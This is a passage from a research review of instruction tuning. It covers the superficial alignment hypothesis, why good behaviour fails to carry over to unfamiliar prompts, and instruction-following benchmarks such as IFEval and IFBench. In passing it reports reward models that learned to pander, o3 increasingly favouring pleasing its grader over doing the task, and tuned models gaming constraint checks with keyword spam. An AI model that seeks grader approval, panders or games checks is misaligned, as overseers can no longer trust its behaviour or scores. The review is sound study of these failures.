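One of their comparisons casts doubt on LIMA's method of evaluation. They tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems, then tested both on GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. The copy tuned on LIMA's data solved 14.7% of the test problems and the other solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA-style response 84.4% of the time and the maths-tuned one 0.24%. A judge can evidently favour a wrong answer because it is written in a pleasant style. The win rates for response tuning and the hand-written rules have the same weakness, since they also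 come from a language model's preferences.

However, a rising score doesn't prove that the ability is new. An and colleagues measured 55.7% on GSM8K for an untuned Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later model, when its prompt contained eight worked solutions, which is higher than Llama-3-8B scored after training on 1,000 problems. The comparison is rough because the models and test conditions differ, but the base model may already have been able to do much of what tuning seemed to teach it, given the right prompt. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that tuned models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". They also showed that tuning can add facts from after pre-training, which is a clearer case of learning.

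### Measuring the hypothesis by program length

The dispute continued partly because nobody had defined "capabilities" or "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replied to the critics in February 2026 with a definition that avoids both words. They ask how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task when it has access to the model:

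C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T using model θ

If the task is school maths, one problem might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and a program scores a point for answering "five". Without a language model, a program that solves 70% of such problems would presumably be very long, because it has to understand English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. With a pre-trained model, the program might contain only a few worked solutions to put before each question. It could instead contain training examples and code to tune the model on them, or a set of changes to the model's parameters. The program's length is the compressed size of everything it contains, not counting the model and standard software libraries.

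On this definition, the hypothesis is that a pre-trained model makes many complex tasks achievable with a short program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested Olmo 3 32B after the first stage of its base training. Without adaptation, the models in their study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. With a program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, Olmo 3 32B solved 72.2%.

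A program of about 151 kilobytes raised the score further to 78.4%, and even the longest programs did little better. The first 545 bytes therefore raised the score much more than the next 150,000. This largely reconciles the two sides, because a little information can produce good performance while the last few points may require a great deal. The critics had read the hypothesis as the stronger claim that performance would quickly stop improving.

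Post-training shortens the programs further. The pre-trained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, but programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference to the post-trained version's score. This may be partly because post-training had already included GSM8K's training problems.

This measure has limitations. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so every reported length is an upper limit. The length also excludes the work of finding the program, which may have involved a large dataset and many training runs. The score is an average over one fixed distribution of inputs, so it doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar prompts. A 545-byte program that works on GSM8K may work less well on reworded problems or problems in Welsh, and its length doesn't show whether it will.

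In the position paper *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) instead ask whether the base model could already produce the behaviour within a practical number of attempts. If it gives a correct proof once in a hundred tries and the tuned model does so every time, tuning has elicited an ability, but if the base model would in practice never produce the proof, tuning has created one. They classify much of instruction following and format control as elicitation.

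The training method alone does not settle whether instruction tuning taught a new ability or brought out an existing one. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for diverging from the starting model, as in InstructGPT, mostly makes existing responses more or less likely. For a response that starts with a probability of 1% to overtake one with 50%, its reward must be higher by more than β × log 50, or about 3.9β, where β is the strength of the penalty. But if the example responses come from a stronger model or from a search, SFT can introduce behaviour that the base model would almost never produce.

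### What changes inside the model

Researchers can also compare the internals of a base model and its tuned version. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates an internal state for every token position. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones.

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, September 2026) examined the attention heads that matter when a prompt contradicts what the model has learned. One prompt stated that Lionel Messi plays basketball and ended with an unfinished sentence about his sport for the model to complete. Some heads push the model towards the answer in the prompt ("basketball") and others towards the one it learned ("football"). The study compared three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with their tuned versions.

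Tuning cut the share of cases in which the Llama model followed the false statement from 67.5% to 26.3%, with similar drops for the other two models. But largely the same heads were important before and after tuning. The overlap between the sets of important heads was 0.60 to 0.82, where 1 would mean identical sets and two lists of ten that share nine heads would score 0.82. Switching off the five heads that most favoured the prompt made the models follow it less often, while switching off random heads had almost no effect. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning changed the strength of existing components and did not build new ones, although in Qwen and Gemma the connections between heads changed more than the heads themselves.

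The tuned models' new scepticism mostly disappeared when the same false claim came in a fluent passage with supporting detail. They accepted it in 88% to 99% of cases, almost as often as the base models did. The prompts also lacked a chat template, which is unusual input for a tuned model, so these percentages may not apply to normal use.

Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (November 2026) distinguishes what a model represents from what it answers. He tested what the model represents by training probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the model's internal states. He then asked the model about the same property. He measured both the probes and the answers with d′, which is 0 when their scores separate two classes no better than chance and negative when the scores rank the classes the wrong way round.

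His clearest case of post-training helping is negation. Probes perfectly separated true from false sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" in all six base models, which shows that the models represented whether the statements were true. But the Apertus 1.5 8B base model's answers had a d′ of −0.88, which rose to the maximum of 4.54 after SFT. OLMo 2 7B rose from 0.80 to 3.36. SFT taught these models to use information they already represented.

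Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes could again tell the texts apart, but the models' answers were often at or below chance, and post-training lowered d′ by a further 0.34 on average. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the drop on textbook summaries appeared at the SFT stage, and later stages added little.

Laubrock tested which layers carry the effect of tuning by joining the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the SFT version −0.04. A hybrid with the first eight of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT version scored 0.59, while the reverse combination scored −0.50. The early layers therefore carried the difference, whereas one would expect it to be in the last layers if tuning only adjusted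 the style of the output. The reverse combination scored worse than either original, so joining the models also has effects of its own. For negation, the middle layers mattered most.

Swapping internal states between versions showed where tuning had changed the model. From the middle layers onwards, the change was mainly in the positions after the text, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In earlier layers, tuning had sometimes changed the representation of the text itself. At layer 12 of OLMo 2, the states for the negated statement alone accounted for 82% of the improvement. Laubrock regards the results as partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Most of the information came from pre-training, but tuning changed more than the format of the answer, and its effects began well before the final layers.

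### How selection can fail on unfamiliar prompts

When tuning creates an ability, the model can fail on an unfamiliar prompt because the ability doesn't extend that far, and it then needs more training on that kind of task. A small amount of data may be enough to repair a failure if tuning instead selects an ability the model already has. LIMA was tuned on 1,000 examples that included no conversations, and it failed to follow the user within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 example conversations, failed responses fell from 15 out of 42 to 1 out of 46.

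But a model that selects from what it already has can also select wrongly, and the wrong response may still be fluent and knowledgeable. LIMA's training data included 13 examples of refusing a harmful or offensive request. The model responded safely to six of ten test prompts with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. One user wanted something that would "look natural" to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, and LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it. LIMA was able to refuse, since it had refused other requests, but this one did not trigger a refusal.

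Laubrock deliberately produced such a failure. He tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in some runs added 1,994 news texts correctly labeled as human or AI-written. Adding the labeled texts raised the model's sensitivity (d′) from −0.30 to 4.28 on new texts of the same kind and from −0.12 to 1.39 on textbook summaries, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on short chat messages.

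The tuned model still represented who had written the chats, since a probe trained on them worked about as well as before. But its answers followed the features that distinguish AI from human writing in news, and in the chats those features indicated the wrong author. A developer who tested this model only on news and textbooks would have concluded that it could recognise AI writing.

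## Why can good behaviour in training fail to carry over to new prompts?

All of Laubrock's labelled examples were news texts, so they could not rule out the features that misled his model about chat messages. Likewise, the examples used in any instruction tuning cannot rule out features that mislead the model only on kinds of prompts they don't include.

### Training loss and loss in use

Training lowers the model's average loss on the training prompts, but what matters to users is its average loss on their own prompts. Write p(x) for the share of training prompts that are of kind x, q(x) for the share of that kind in use, and L(x) for the model's loss on it. Then:

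Training loss = sum over all x of p(x) × L(x)

Loss in use = sum over all x of q(x) × L(x)

Suppose 90% of the training prompts are English and 10% French, while users write half of their prompts in each language. The model's loss is 0.2 on English and 1.0 on French. The training loss is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28, but the loss on users' prompts is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6.

A developer who knows q can correct for this by multiplying the loss on each training example by q(x)/p(x), which is called importance weighting. English examples get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and French examples get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted training loss is then 0.6, which equals the loss in use, so training that lowers the weighted loss also lowers the loss in use.

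Now suppose that users write 40% of their prompts in English, 40% in French and 20% in Welsh. The weight for Welsh would be 0.2/0, which is undefined, and the training data contain no Welsh examples to apply it to. The weighted loss covers only English and French and comes to 0.48. With the same training data, the true loss in use would be 0.88 if the model's loss on Welsh is 2, and 1.48 if it is 5.

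*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for classifiers, the importance-weighted training loss equals the loss in use for every possible model if the training distribution gives some probability to everything that occurs in use. If the training distribution misses anything, the weighted loss is lower than the loss in use for every model.

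A gap in the training data doesn't always cause errors. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which points of two colours fill four squares, but the training data cover only the two squares on the left. In one version of the task, importance weighting still did well on all four squares, and in another it failed completely. Their own method worked on the second version, but it needed a labelled example from each square missing from the training data.

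A language model's training set can miss a kind of prompt entirely even when that kind has a nonzero probability in the training distribution. If it makes up one in 100,000 of the distribution, a set of 13,000 prompts, the size of InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning set, has an 88% chance of containing none. Developers may not notice the gap. Fang and colleagues point out that standard statistical tests can detect that two distributions differ, but not whether one contains something the other lacks entirely.

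A model tuned only on English and French examples will still answer a Welsh prompt, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. Many different sets of parameters would fit those examples equally well but give different answers to the Welsh prompt, so the examples don't determine the answer on their own. It also depends on the knowledge and tendencies the model acquired in pre-training and on how the training algorithm adjusts them.

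### Two rules that fit the same examples

The missing prompts can also be in the same language as the training prompts. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, suggest that instruction tuning can fail to separate following instructions from imitating an agreeable person, because the two often lead to the same response. For example, both would produce a recipe for someone who wants one.

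Two rules can give the same response on almost every training prompt but differ more often in use. For example, "do what is asked" might be right on all 100 training prompts, while "say what an agreeable person would say" gives the same response on 98 of them. On the other two, a user asks for the mistakes in an essay, and an agreeable person would praise it instead. If people ask for criticism more often once the model is in use, the two rules might disagree on 30 prompts in 100.

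| What the model has learned | Right on 100 training prompts | Right on 100 prompts in use |
|---|---|---|
| Do what is asked | 100 | 100 |
| Say what an agreeable person would say | 98 | 70 |
| The agreeable rule, with the two exceptions memorised | 100 | 70 |

A developer who looks only at the training score cannot tell the top row from the bottom row. Testing on a random split wouldn't help much, since the rules would give different answers on only about 2% of the test prompts.

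Bayes' rule shows roughly how pre-training can decide between them. Suppose the learner assumes that each training response has a 5% chance of breaking the rule behind the data. Each essay prompt then multiplies the odds in favour of "do what is asked" by 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the two together multiply them by 361. The other 98 prompts leave the odds unchanged. If the rules started out equally plausible, "do what is asked" ends up far more plausible. If pre-training had made the agreeable rule 1,000 times more plausible, that rule would still be favoured by almost 3 to 1. If the raters had preferred praise on those two prompts, the evidence would have favoured the agreeable rule.

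A few training examples can change how a language model generalises. Clymer and colleagues trained models to judge responses and replaced 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the test distribution. This completely changed how the model generalised for most of the distribution shifts they tried, including one that tested for pandering to users.

The exception was a training set in which the better response was always the shorter one. Even when 10% of the examples favoured long responses, the model still preferred short ones. But it fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the researchers suspect that it memorised those examples, as in the bottom row of the table.

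### Early experiments on shortcuts

Before anyone compared competing rules in this way, researchers tested whether tuned models used the instruction in a prompt at all. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) is an influential example. The models had to say whether one passage implies another, a task that the developers of T0, one of the tuned models, had kept out of its training. Webson and Pavlick placed one of more than 30 texts between the two passages. Some described the task properly, some asked for a different task, and some were irrelevant.

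The best model was T0++, an 11-billion-parameter version of T0 fine-tuned on extra datasets. Without worked examples, it scored 78% with the instruction "Are we justified in saying" before the second passage. It also scored 78% when the instruction was to judge whether the passage was grammatically correct. Every passage was grammatical, so following that instruction would have meant answering yes each time and scoring 52.7%. With a remark about Middle English in place of an instruction, T0++ scored 72%.

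T0++, the model with the most instruction tuning, was the only one that did significantly better on average with proper instructions than with any of the alternatives. But the words the models had to answer with often mattered more than the instruction. For example, the 3-billion-parameter T0 learned faster from a misleading question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a correct instruction answered with "cat" or "dog".

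Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% after the remark about Middle English. Two years later, they and two colleagues tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo et al., 2023), which gave people online similar prompts with easier examples. After the same kind of remark, people scored 79% and T0++ scored 83%. People apparently assume that when they see two passages and a yes-or-no choice, they should judge whether one passage follows from the other. The models' success with irrelevant text is therefore weak evidence that they rely on shortcuts.

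The results for misleading instructions held up better. This time the researchers chose passages for which the stated task and the implication task have opposite answers. People did the stated task. T0++ and Flan-T5, both tuned by SFT alone, tended to judge implication regardless of the instruction, and GPT-3.5 did so less often. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was closer to the human pattern but inconsistent. When instructed to judge whether two passages had the same meaning, it judged implication every time.

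In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tested what models learn from instructions during tuning. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Super-NaturalInstructions, using only supervised fine-tuning. For classification tasks, they cut each task definition down to a list of the allowed answers, and for writing tasks they deleted it. Models tuned and tested this way did almost as well on new tasks as models given the full definitions. In a separate experiment, they gave the model worked examples with wrong answers during tuning. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task, and a slight difference with 200.

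They also compared tuning with random guessing on the classification tasks. The untuned model gave an allowed answer 27% of the time and the correct one 12.78% of the time. After tuning on one example per task, those figures rose to 97% and 43%. But a program that picked at random from the allowed answers got 42.6% right, so nearly all of the gain in correct answers could have come from learning which answers were allowed. With 200 examples per task, the model got 52% right, which guessing doesn't explain.

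T0 also did poorly on Super-NaturalInstructions partly because only about 65% of its classification answers were among the allowed options. When Kung and Peng restricted it to those options, its score rose from 34% to 51%, above that of their own tuned model.

The evidence against instruction following is weak in one respect, because the prompts with shortened definitions still contained two correct worked examples, from which the model could have worked out the task. Alpaca, an assistant tuned on more varied requests, depended more on definitions, and its score on writing tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when the definition was missing. The only models in these experiments trained with RLHF were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI had barely described their training.

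### Reward models that learned a different rule

Clymer and colleagues tested the problem on a larger scale in November 2023, using reward models, which score responses in RLHF. They trained LLaMA-30B to pick the better of two responses to an instruction, so guessing would score 50%. They built 69 distribution shifts in eight categories. Six categories involved large changes, such as a new subject, a harder problem or Spanish instead of English. The other two tested whether the model had learned particular wrong rules, such as favouring whatever a typical person would say.

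To separate a missing ability from an unused one, the researchers defined a measure called elicitation:

Elicitation = S / T

S is the model's accuracy on the test distribution after training on a different one. T is its accuracy after training on the test distribution itself, which is used as an estimate of what the model can do. When T is close to 100%, guessing gives an elicitation of about 50%, so even 60% is poor.

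| Trained to judge | Tested on | S | T | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles | Pandering to the user | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| Python programs | US history | 84% | 97% | 87% |
| Python programs | Common misconceptions | 59% | 94% | 63% |
| Maths | Rewards offered for disobeying | 46% | 92% | 50% |
| Python programs | Requests for a wrong answer | 42% | 95% | 45% |
| Pattern puzzles | Questions that tempt people into logical mistakes | 13% | 100% | 13% |
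| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12% | 100% | 12% |

The lower rows are evidence that the model had not learned to recognise whether a response follows an instruction, although the jump from Python to US history would suggest that it had. In a simplified version of the test with rewards, the user asks for an animal that barks and says not to answer in capitals, even though capitals would earn $100. This would be easy for a model that had learned to judge whether responses follow instructions, but the maths-trained model scored about the same as guessing.

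The two lowest scores are stronger evidence. A confused model would be right about half the time, but in these two cases the model preferred the wrong response almost nine times out of ten, so it must have been consistently applying some other rule. For instance, when the instruction asked for an unhelpful answer, the model chose the helpful one.

Clymer and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, gave a clue to the rule the reward model had learned. The trained reward model chose the response to which the untuned model assigned a higher probability on 70% of test examples, but it chose the correct response on only 66%. The researchers suspect that tuning more readily teaches a model to use features that are common in pre-training text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, though they call their evidence for this weak. They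 did not find that the reward model used perplexity itself.

Larger models generalised better across the big changes of subject and difficulty, but on average they did no better on the tests for wrong rules. Methods that use the reward model's internal states also had limited success. The best one did about as well as guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 hardest shifts.

A reward model only scores responses, and the assistant trained with it might generalise differently than it does. Reinforcement learning can also exploit the reward model's mistakes, so a reward model that is accurate on average may still be unsafe to train against.

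### Training that changes weights and leaves policies alone

The toy case treats the rules as rivals that were already available to the model. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, turned this idea into an experiment in July 2026. A policy is a way of responding to prompts, and a conditional policy responds differently to different kinds. If a model behaves like a mixture of N policies, then its probability of giving response y to prompt x is:

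π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x)

The weights w add up to 1. In the simplest case, reinforcement learning leaves every πᵢ as it was and changes only the weights. Each weight comes from a score ηᵢ through the softmax function, and training changes the scores at this rate:

Change in ηᵢ = wᵢ × (rᵢ − R)

Here rᵢ is the average reward that policy i earns on the training prompts, and R is the average reward of the whole mixture. Training raises the scores of policies that earn more than R and lowers the scores of those that earn less.

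The experiment used two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Suppose each is right on 80% of the questions it answers, and only A questions earn rewards. If the two start with equal weights, Alice's average reward is 0.8, Bob's is 0 and the mixture's is 0.4. With a step size of 1, Alice's score rises by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.2 and Bob's falls by 0.2, so Alice's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

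| Training steps | Alice's weight | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 48% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 55% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 74% | 6% |

Performance on B collapses although neither policy has forgotten anything.

A tie is closer to the earlier toy case, where both rules do equally well on nearly all the training prompts. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that policies with less than the highest reward eventually lose all their weight. Among policies tied for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight gains weight relative to the others. Suppose two policies get a reward of 1 and have weights of 0.6 and 0.3, while a third gets no reward and has a weight of 0.1. After one step, the ratio between the tied policies grows from 2.00 to 2.06. With natural gradient ascent, it would stay at 2.00. So the same data and rewards can produce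 different models, depending on the starting point and the algorithm. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" pattern.

To build a real mixture, the researchers trained Gemma 3 1B Instruct with supervised fine-tuning on 1,500 transcripts, half written as Alice and half as Bob. The questions under the two labels were identical. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 480 questions labelled A, rewarding each correct answer. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

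The result also held with a larger model and without explicit labels. With Gemma 3 27B, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the trained label and fell from 44% to zero on the other. In another test, the researchers replaced the labels with two collections of questions. Rewarding correct answers on the reading comprehension collection raised accuracy there from 17% to 34% and cut it from 37% to zero on the other collection.

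In another version, without names, one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Rewarding only correct answers on the Chinese policy's label made the model reason in Chinese on 95% of the other label's questions too, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 55% to 11%.

A further experiment used years as labels. Three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions fixed the behaviour for each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. A developer who regularly retrained on recent prompts would always have a model that failed on the next year's.

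The researchers call their construction deliberately simple and artificial, and present it as proof that such failures can exist, without claiming that natural ones look like this. The construction also guarantees failure, because no policy in the first mixture answered both labels and none in the last answered 2027 questions, so changing the mixture weights could not have produced good behaviour there. A model with real pre-training probably contains a policy that would behave well, but how much weight that policy starts with is an open question. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) tries to make questions like this measurable, with a formal account of the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

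### Why models often generalise anyway

If missing data made behaviour on new prompts arbitrary, researchers would observe far more failures than they do. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages that were rare in its tuning data, and models tuned only on poems could write ordinary prose. A LLaMA reward model trained on normal Python programs kept 96% elicitation on programs in an altered version of the language. Pre-training had probably already made the intended behaviour easy to reach.

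The same training can work on one model and do little for another. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour in areas the training had left out. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

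Another recent test compared doing the task with pleasing the grader, two motives that coincide during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that o3 increasingly favoured pleasing the grader over doing the task as reinforcement learning went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both motives would presumably have earned high rewards in either model, so no one could have predicted from their overlap which model would favour the grader.

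The argument does not predict where a large model will fail, but a developer could sometimes learn a good deal about this by testing a smaller related model first. Across the 69 shifts, the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model correlated at 0.95 with that of the 30-billion-parameter one. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.90. Clymer and colleagues caution that their models were all within a factor of ten in size, so the method may not work across larger gaps.

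## Do assistants follow kinds of instruction they were not trained on?

Output constraints are convenient for testing whether models fail on unfamiliar instructions, because a short program can often check whether a response meets one. Researchers can invent a new constraint, add it to an ordinary request and count how often a model complies. Leading assistants in 2026 do much better on this kind of test than those of mid-2025. It is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to constraints that nobody has published yet, because developers have had time to train on constraints similar to the published ones.

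### Checking a constraint with a program

The earlier request was for a summary in exactly 40 words without the word "government". A program can check both requirements by splitting the response at the spaces, counting the pieces, and searching for the forbidden word. It doesn't check whether the summary is any good, so a response that repeated one unrelated word 40 times would pass.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google used such programs to build IFEval, a test with 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint (*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, 2023). The types include word counts, required and forbidden keywords, all-lowercase responses, and responses without commas. They attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to each of a set of ordinary requests. They then used a language model to find illogical combinations and vary the wording, and checked the results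 by hand.

A strict check rejects some responses that a person would accept. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks prevent a match. IFEval therefore also has a loose score. The program makes eight versions of the response by removing any combination, or none, of the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. This means it accepts some responses that break the instruction, since deleting the first line can bring an overlong response under its word limit.

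Scores also depend on whether researchers count constraints or prompts, because a model passes a prompt only if its response meets every constraint in it. A model that meets each constraint 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 61% of prompts with three constraints. In November 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of IFEval's constraints and passed 76.9% of its prompts under strict scoring. The smaller PaLM 2 S met 55.8% of the constraints and passed 43.1% of the prompts.

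### IFBench and the argument for overfitting

By July 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these models had overfitted, meaning they had learned to follow IFEval's 25 types of constraint but not constraints in general. Some models were trained on these constraints. The technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, for instance, describes training data made by combining generated instructions with constraints from IFEval's list.

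To test for overfitting, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. They collected constraints that users of language models had tried, wrote others themselves, and kept those that a Python program could check. They added most of the constraints to real, unreleased user requests, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the response. Another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, going back to A after Z.

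Pyatkin and colleagues tested models on new constraints, with tasks and scoring that worked as they did in IFEval. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%, though OpenAI's o3 did better. Because only the constraints were new, the researchers attributed the drop to overfitting.

The new constraints are also harder by design. One IFEval prompt sets a limit of just under 487 words for a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, which takes about a dozen words to answer. An IFBench constraint requires the words of a response to run through the alphabet in order, and few people could write a good summary that way. The scores of Tülu 3 8B after SFT and DPO suggest that difficulty matters a lot. It satisfied 45% of IFBench's counting constraints, 35% of those on formatting, 13% of those on sentences and 7% of those on word choice. All four categories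 are new relative to IFEval, so novelty alone doesn't explain why the model's success rate was about six times as high on counting as on word choice. The number of constraints per prompt doesn't explain the lower scores on IFBench either, since IFBench uses at most two and IFEval up to three.

A high IFEval score is therefore a poor guide to performance on other constraints, but the size of the drop doesn't show how much of it comes from overfitting. Clymer and colleagues' elicitation ratio would help separate overfitting from difficulty. If a copy of the model trained on the new constraint types did little better than the original, the difficulty of the new constraints would be the main cause of the drop.

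### What has raised the scores since 2025?

In late November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 at its medium setting had the top score, 83.3%, in *IFBench Benchmark*, a table kept by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed at 82.9%. The benchmark has about 300 prompts, so a score near 83% has a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points, and the three models are effectively tied.

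The top score had hardly moved for half a year. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported the scores in May, when Grok 4.20 led with the same 82.9%. Models from the same developer had similar scores. Three Gemini models scored between 77.1% and 78.0%, and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 75.9% and 73.9%. Three Claude models of very different sizes scored between 54.3% and 58.6%.

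General capability does not explain this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 all scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, yet Claude Opus 4.7 scored at least 15 percentage points lower than the other two on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that training for coding or tool use rarely makes models better at following complex instructions. If he is right, much of the rise in scores since 2025 presumably came from training models specifically to follow constraints.

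Developers have had plenty of material for such training. Pyatkin and colleagues published their checking programs, so anyone can generate practice prompts for the 58 test types. They also published IFTrain, a set of 29 further types meant for training. Some of these closely resemble test types, although Pyatkin and colleagues describe the two sets as separate. Both sets include an instruction to put a given keyword at a specified position in a specified sentence. Both also include an instruction to use palindromes, with one required in the training version and at least ten in the test version.

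Longer reasoning is another possible cause. A model that drafts a response, counts the words and corrects the draft before answering should do better even on a constraint it never saw in training. That would be a useful kind of broader generalisation, but we can't tell from a rising IFBench score whether a model improved this way or through practice on similar constraints.

To tell them apart, researchers could write new constraint types after a model's release, about as hard as the old ones, and check whether the model scores as well on them. IFEval++ tests a smaller change, since it only slightly alters IFEval's prompts. Outsiders can rarely look up which constraints a model was trained on, so the next best evidence comes from experiments on small open models, and two from 2026 are relevant.

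Wei, Su and colleagues (August 2026) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems by RLVR, with no training on constraints, in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*. Average success on IFBench rose by only 1.6 and 3.2 percentage points, and the share of prompts that the models got right at least once in 32 attempts fell by 3.7 and 6.7 points. Better reasoning about maths therefore did little to help these models follow constraints, as Jackson's remark would suggest. Each result comes from a single training run.

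The other experiment compared two training sets. In *LIFT*, published in October, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) built LIFT-Bench, a test in which a model drafts a document on a set topic. Most of its tasks supply an outline with constraints on individual sections, such as a requirement to write one in German. A language model also judges whether each section covers the required content. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, using either IFTrain or their own training set, LIFT-Train. They then tested the copies on these benchmarks and on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, two sets of requests written by people.

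| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench (English) | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Each training set mainly improved the score on the test that resembled it. Training on IFTrain raised the IFBench score by 16 points but did not improve the score on requests written by people. The small changes in the bottom two rows may be noise, but a broad improvement should have been visible there. The model trained on IFTrain also became worse at answering the requests themselves. Its median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and some responses contained little besides the required words. Pyatkin and colleagues had seen the same fault in their own training runs, where a model asked how to price pots of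 flowers printed its required keywords over and over.

So a model can gain a lot on IFBench without becoming generally better at following instructions. This need not have happened to Grok or Gemini, which are far larger and have had more varied training. But LIFT-Bench also has scores for recent assistants, and their ranking differs from the one on IFBench. On tasks whose constraints apply to the whole response, the form closest to IFBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.72 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.71. On IFBench, the previous Claude Opus was at least 17 points behind GPT-5.5. Part of that gap may be due to the particular constraints in IFBench, although the Claude model tested there was also one version older.

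The same results include some evidence of generalisation. When each constraint applied to one section, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 and Kimi K3 0.95, even though existing tests and their training sets rarely limit a constraint to one part of a response. No model scored above 0.85 when the constraints covered the whole document. Goldstein and colleagues could not explain that drop by the number of constraints. Some tasks may be impossible, because the software that generates them doesn't check whether a task's constraints conflict.

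### Instructions that go against habit

The alphabet constraint is unfamiliar, but training does not particularly discourage a model from following it. Other instructions, such as a request for a wrong answer, contradict what tuning has rewarded. The reward models that Clymer and colleagues studied did badly on such requests, and several later experiments have tested assistants on them.

In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in common SFT data and wrote instructions that reverse them. Their test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, in eight categories. One question asks for ten tips on building a good physique but forbids lists and separate paragraphs. Another asks for three sentences with one, two and three typing errors respectively. Language models graded the responses and agreed with human experts 98% of the time.

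The table gives English results for five of the categories. Qwen3-235B comes in a "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an "instruct" version, which answers directly.

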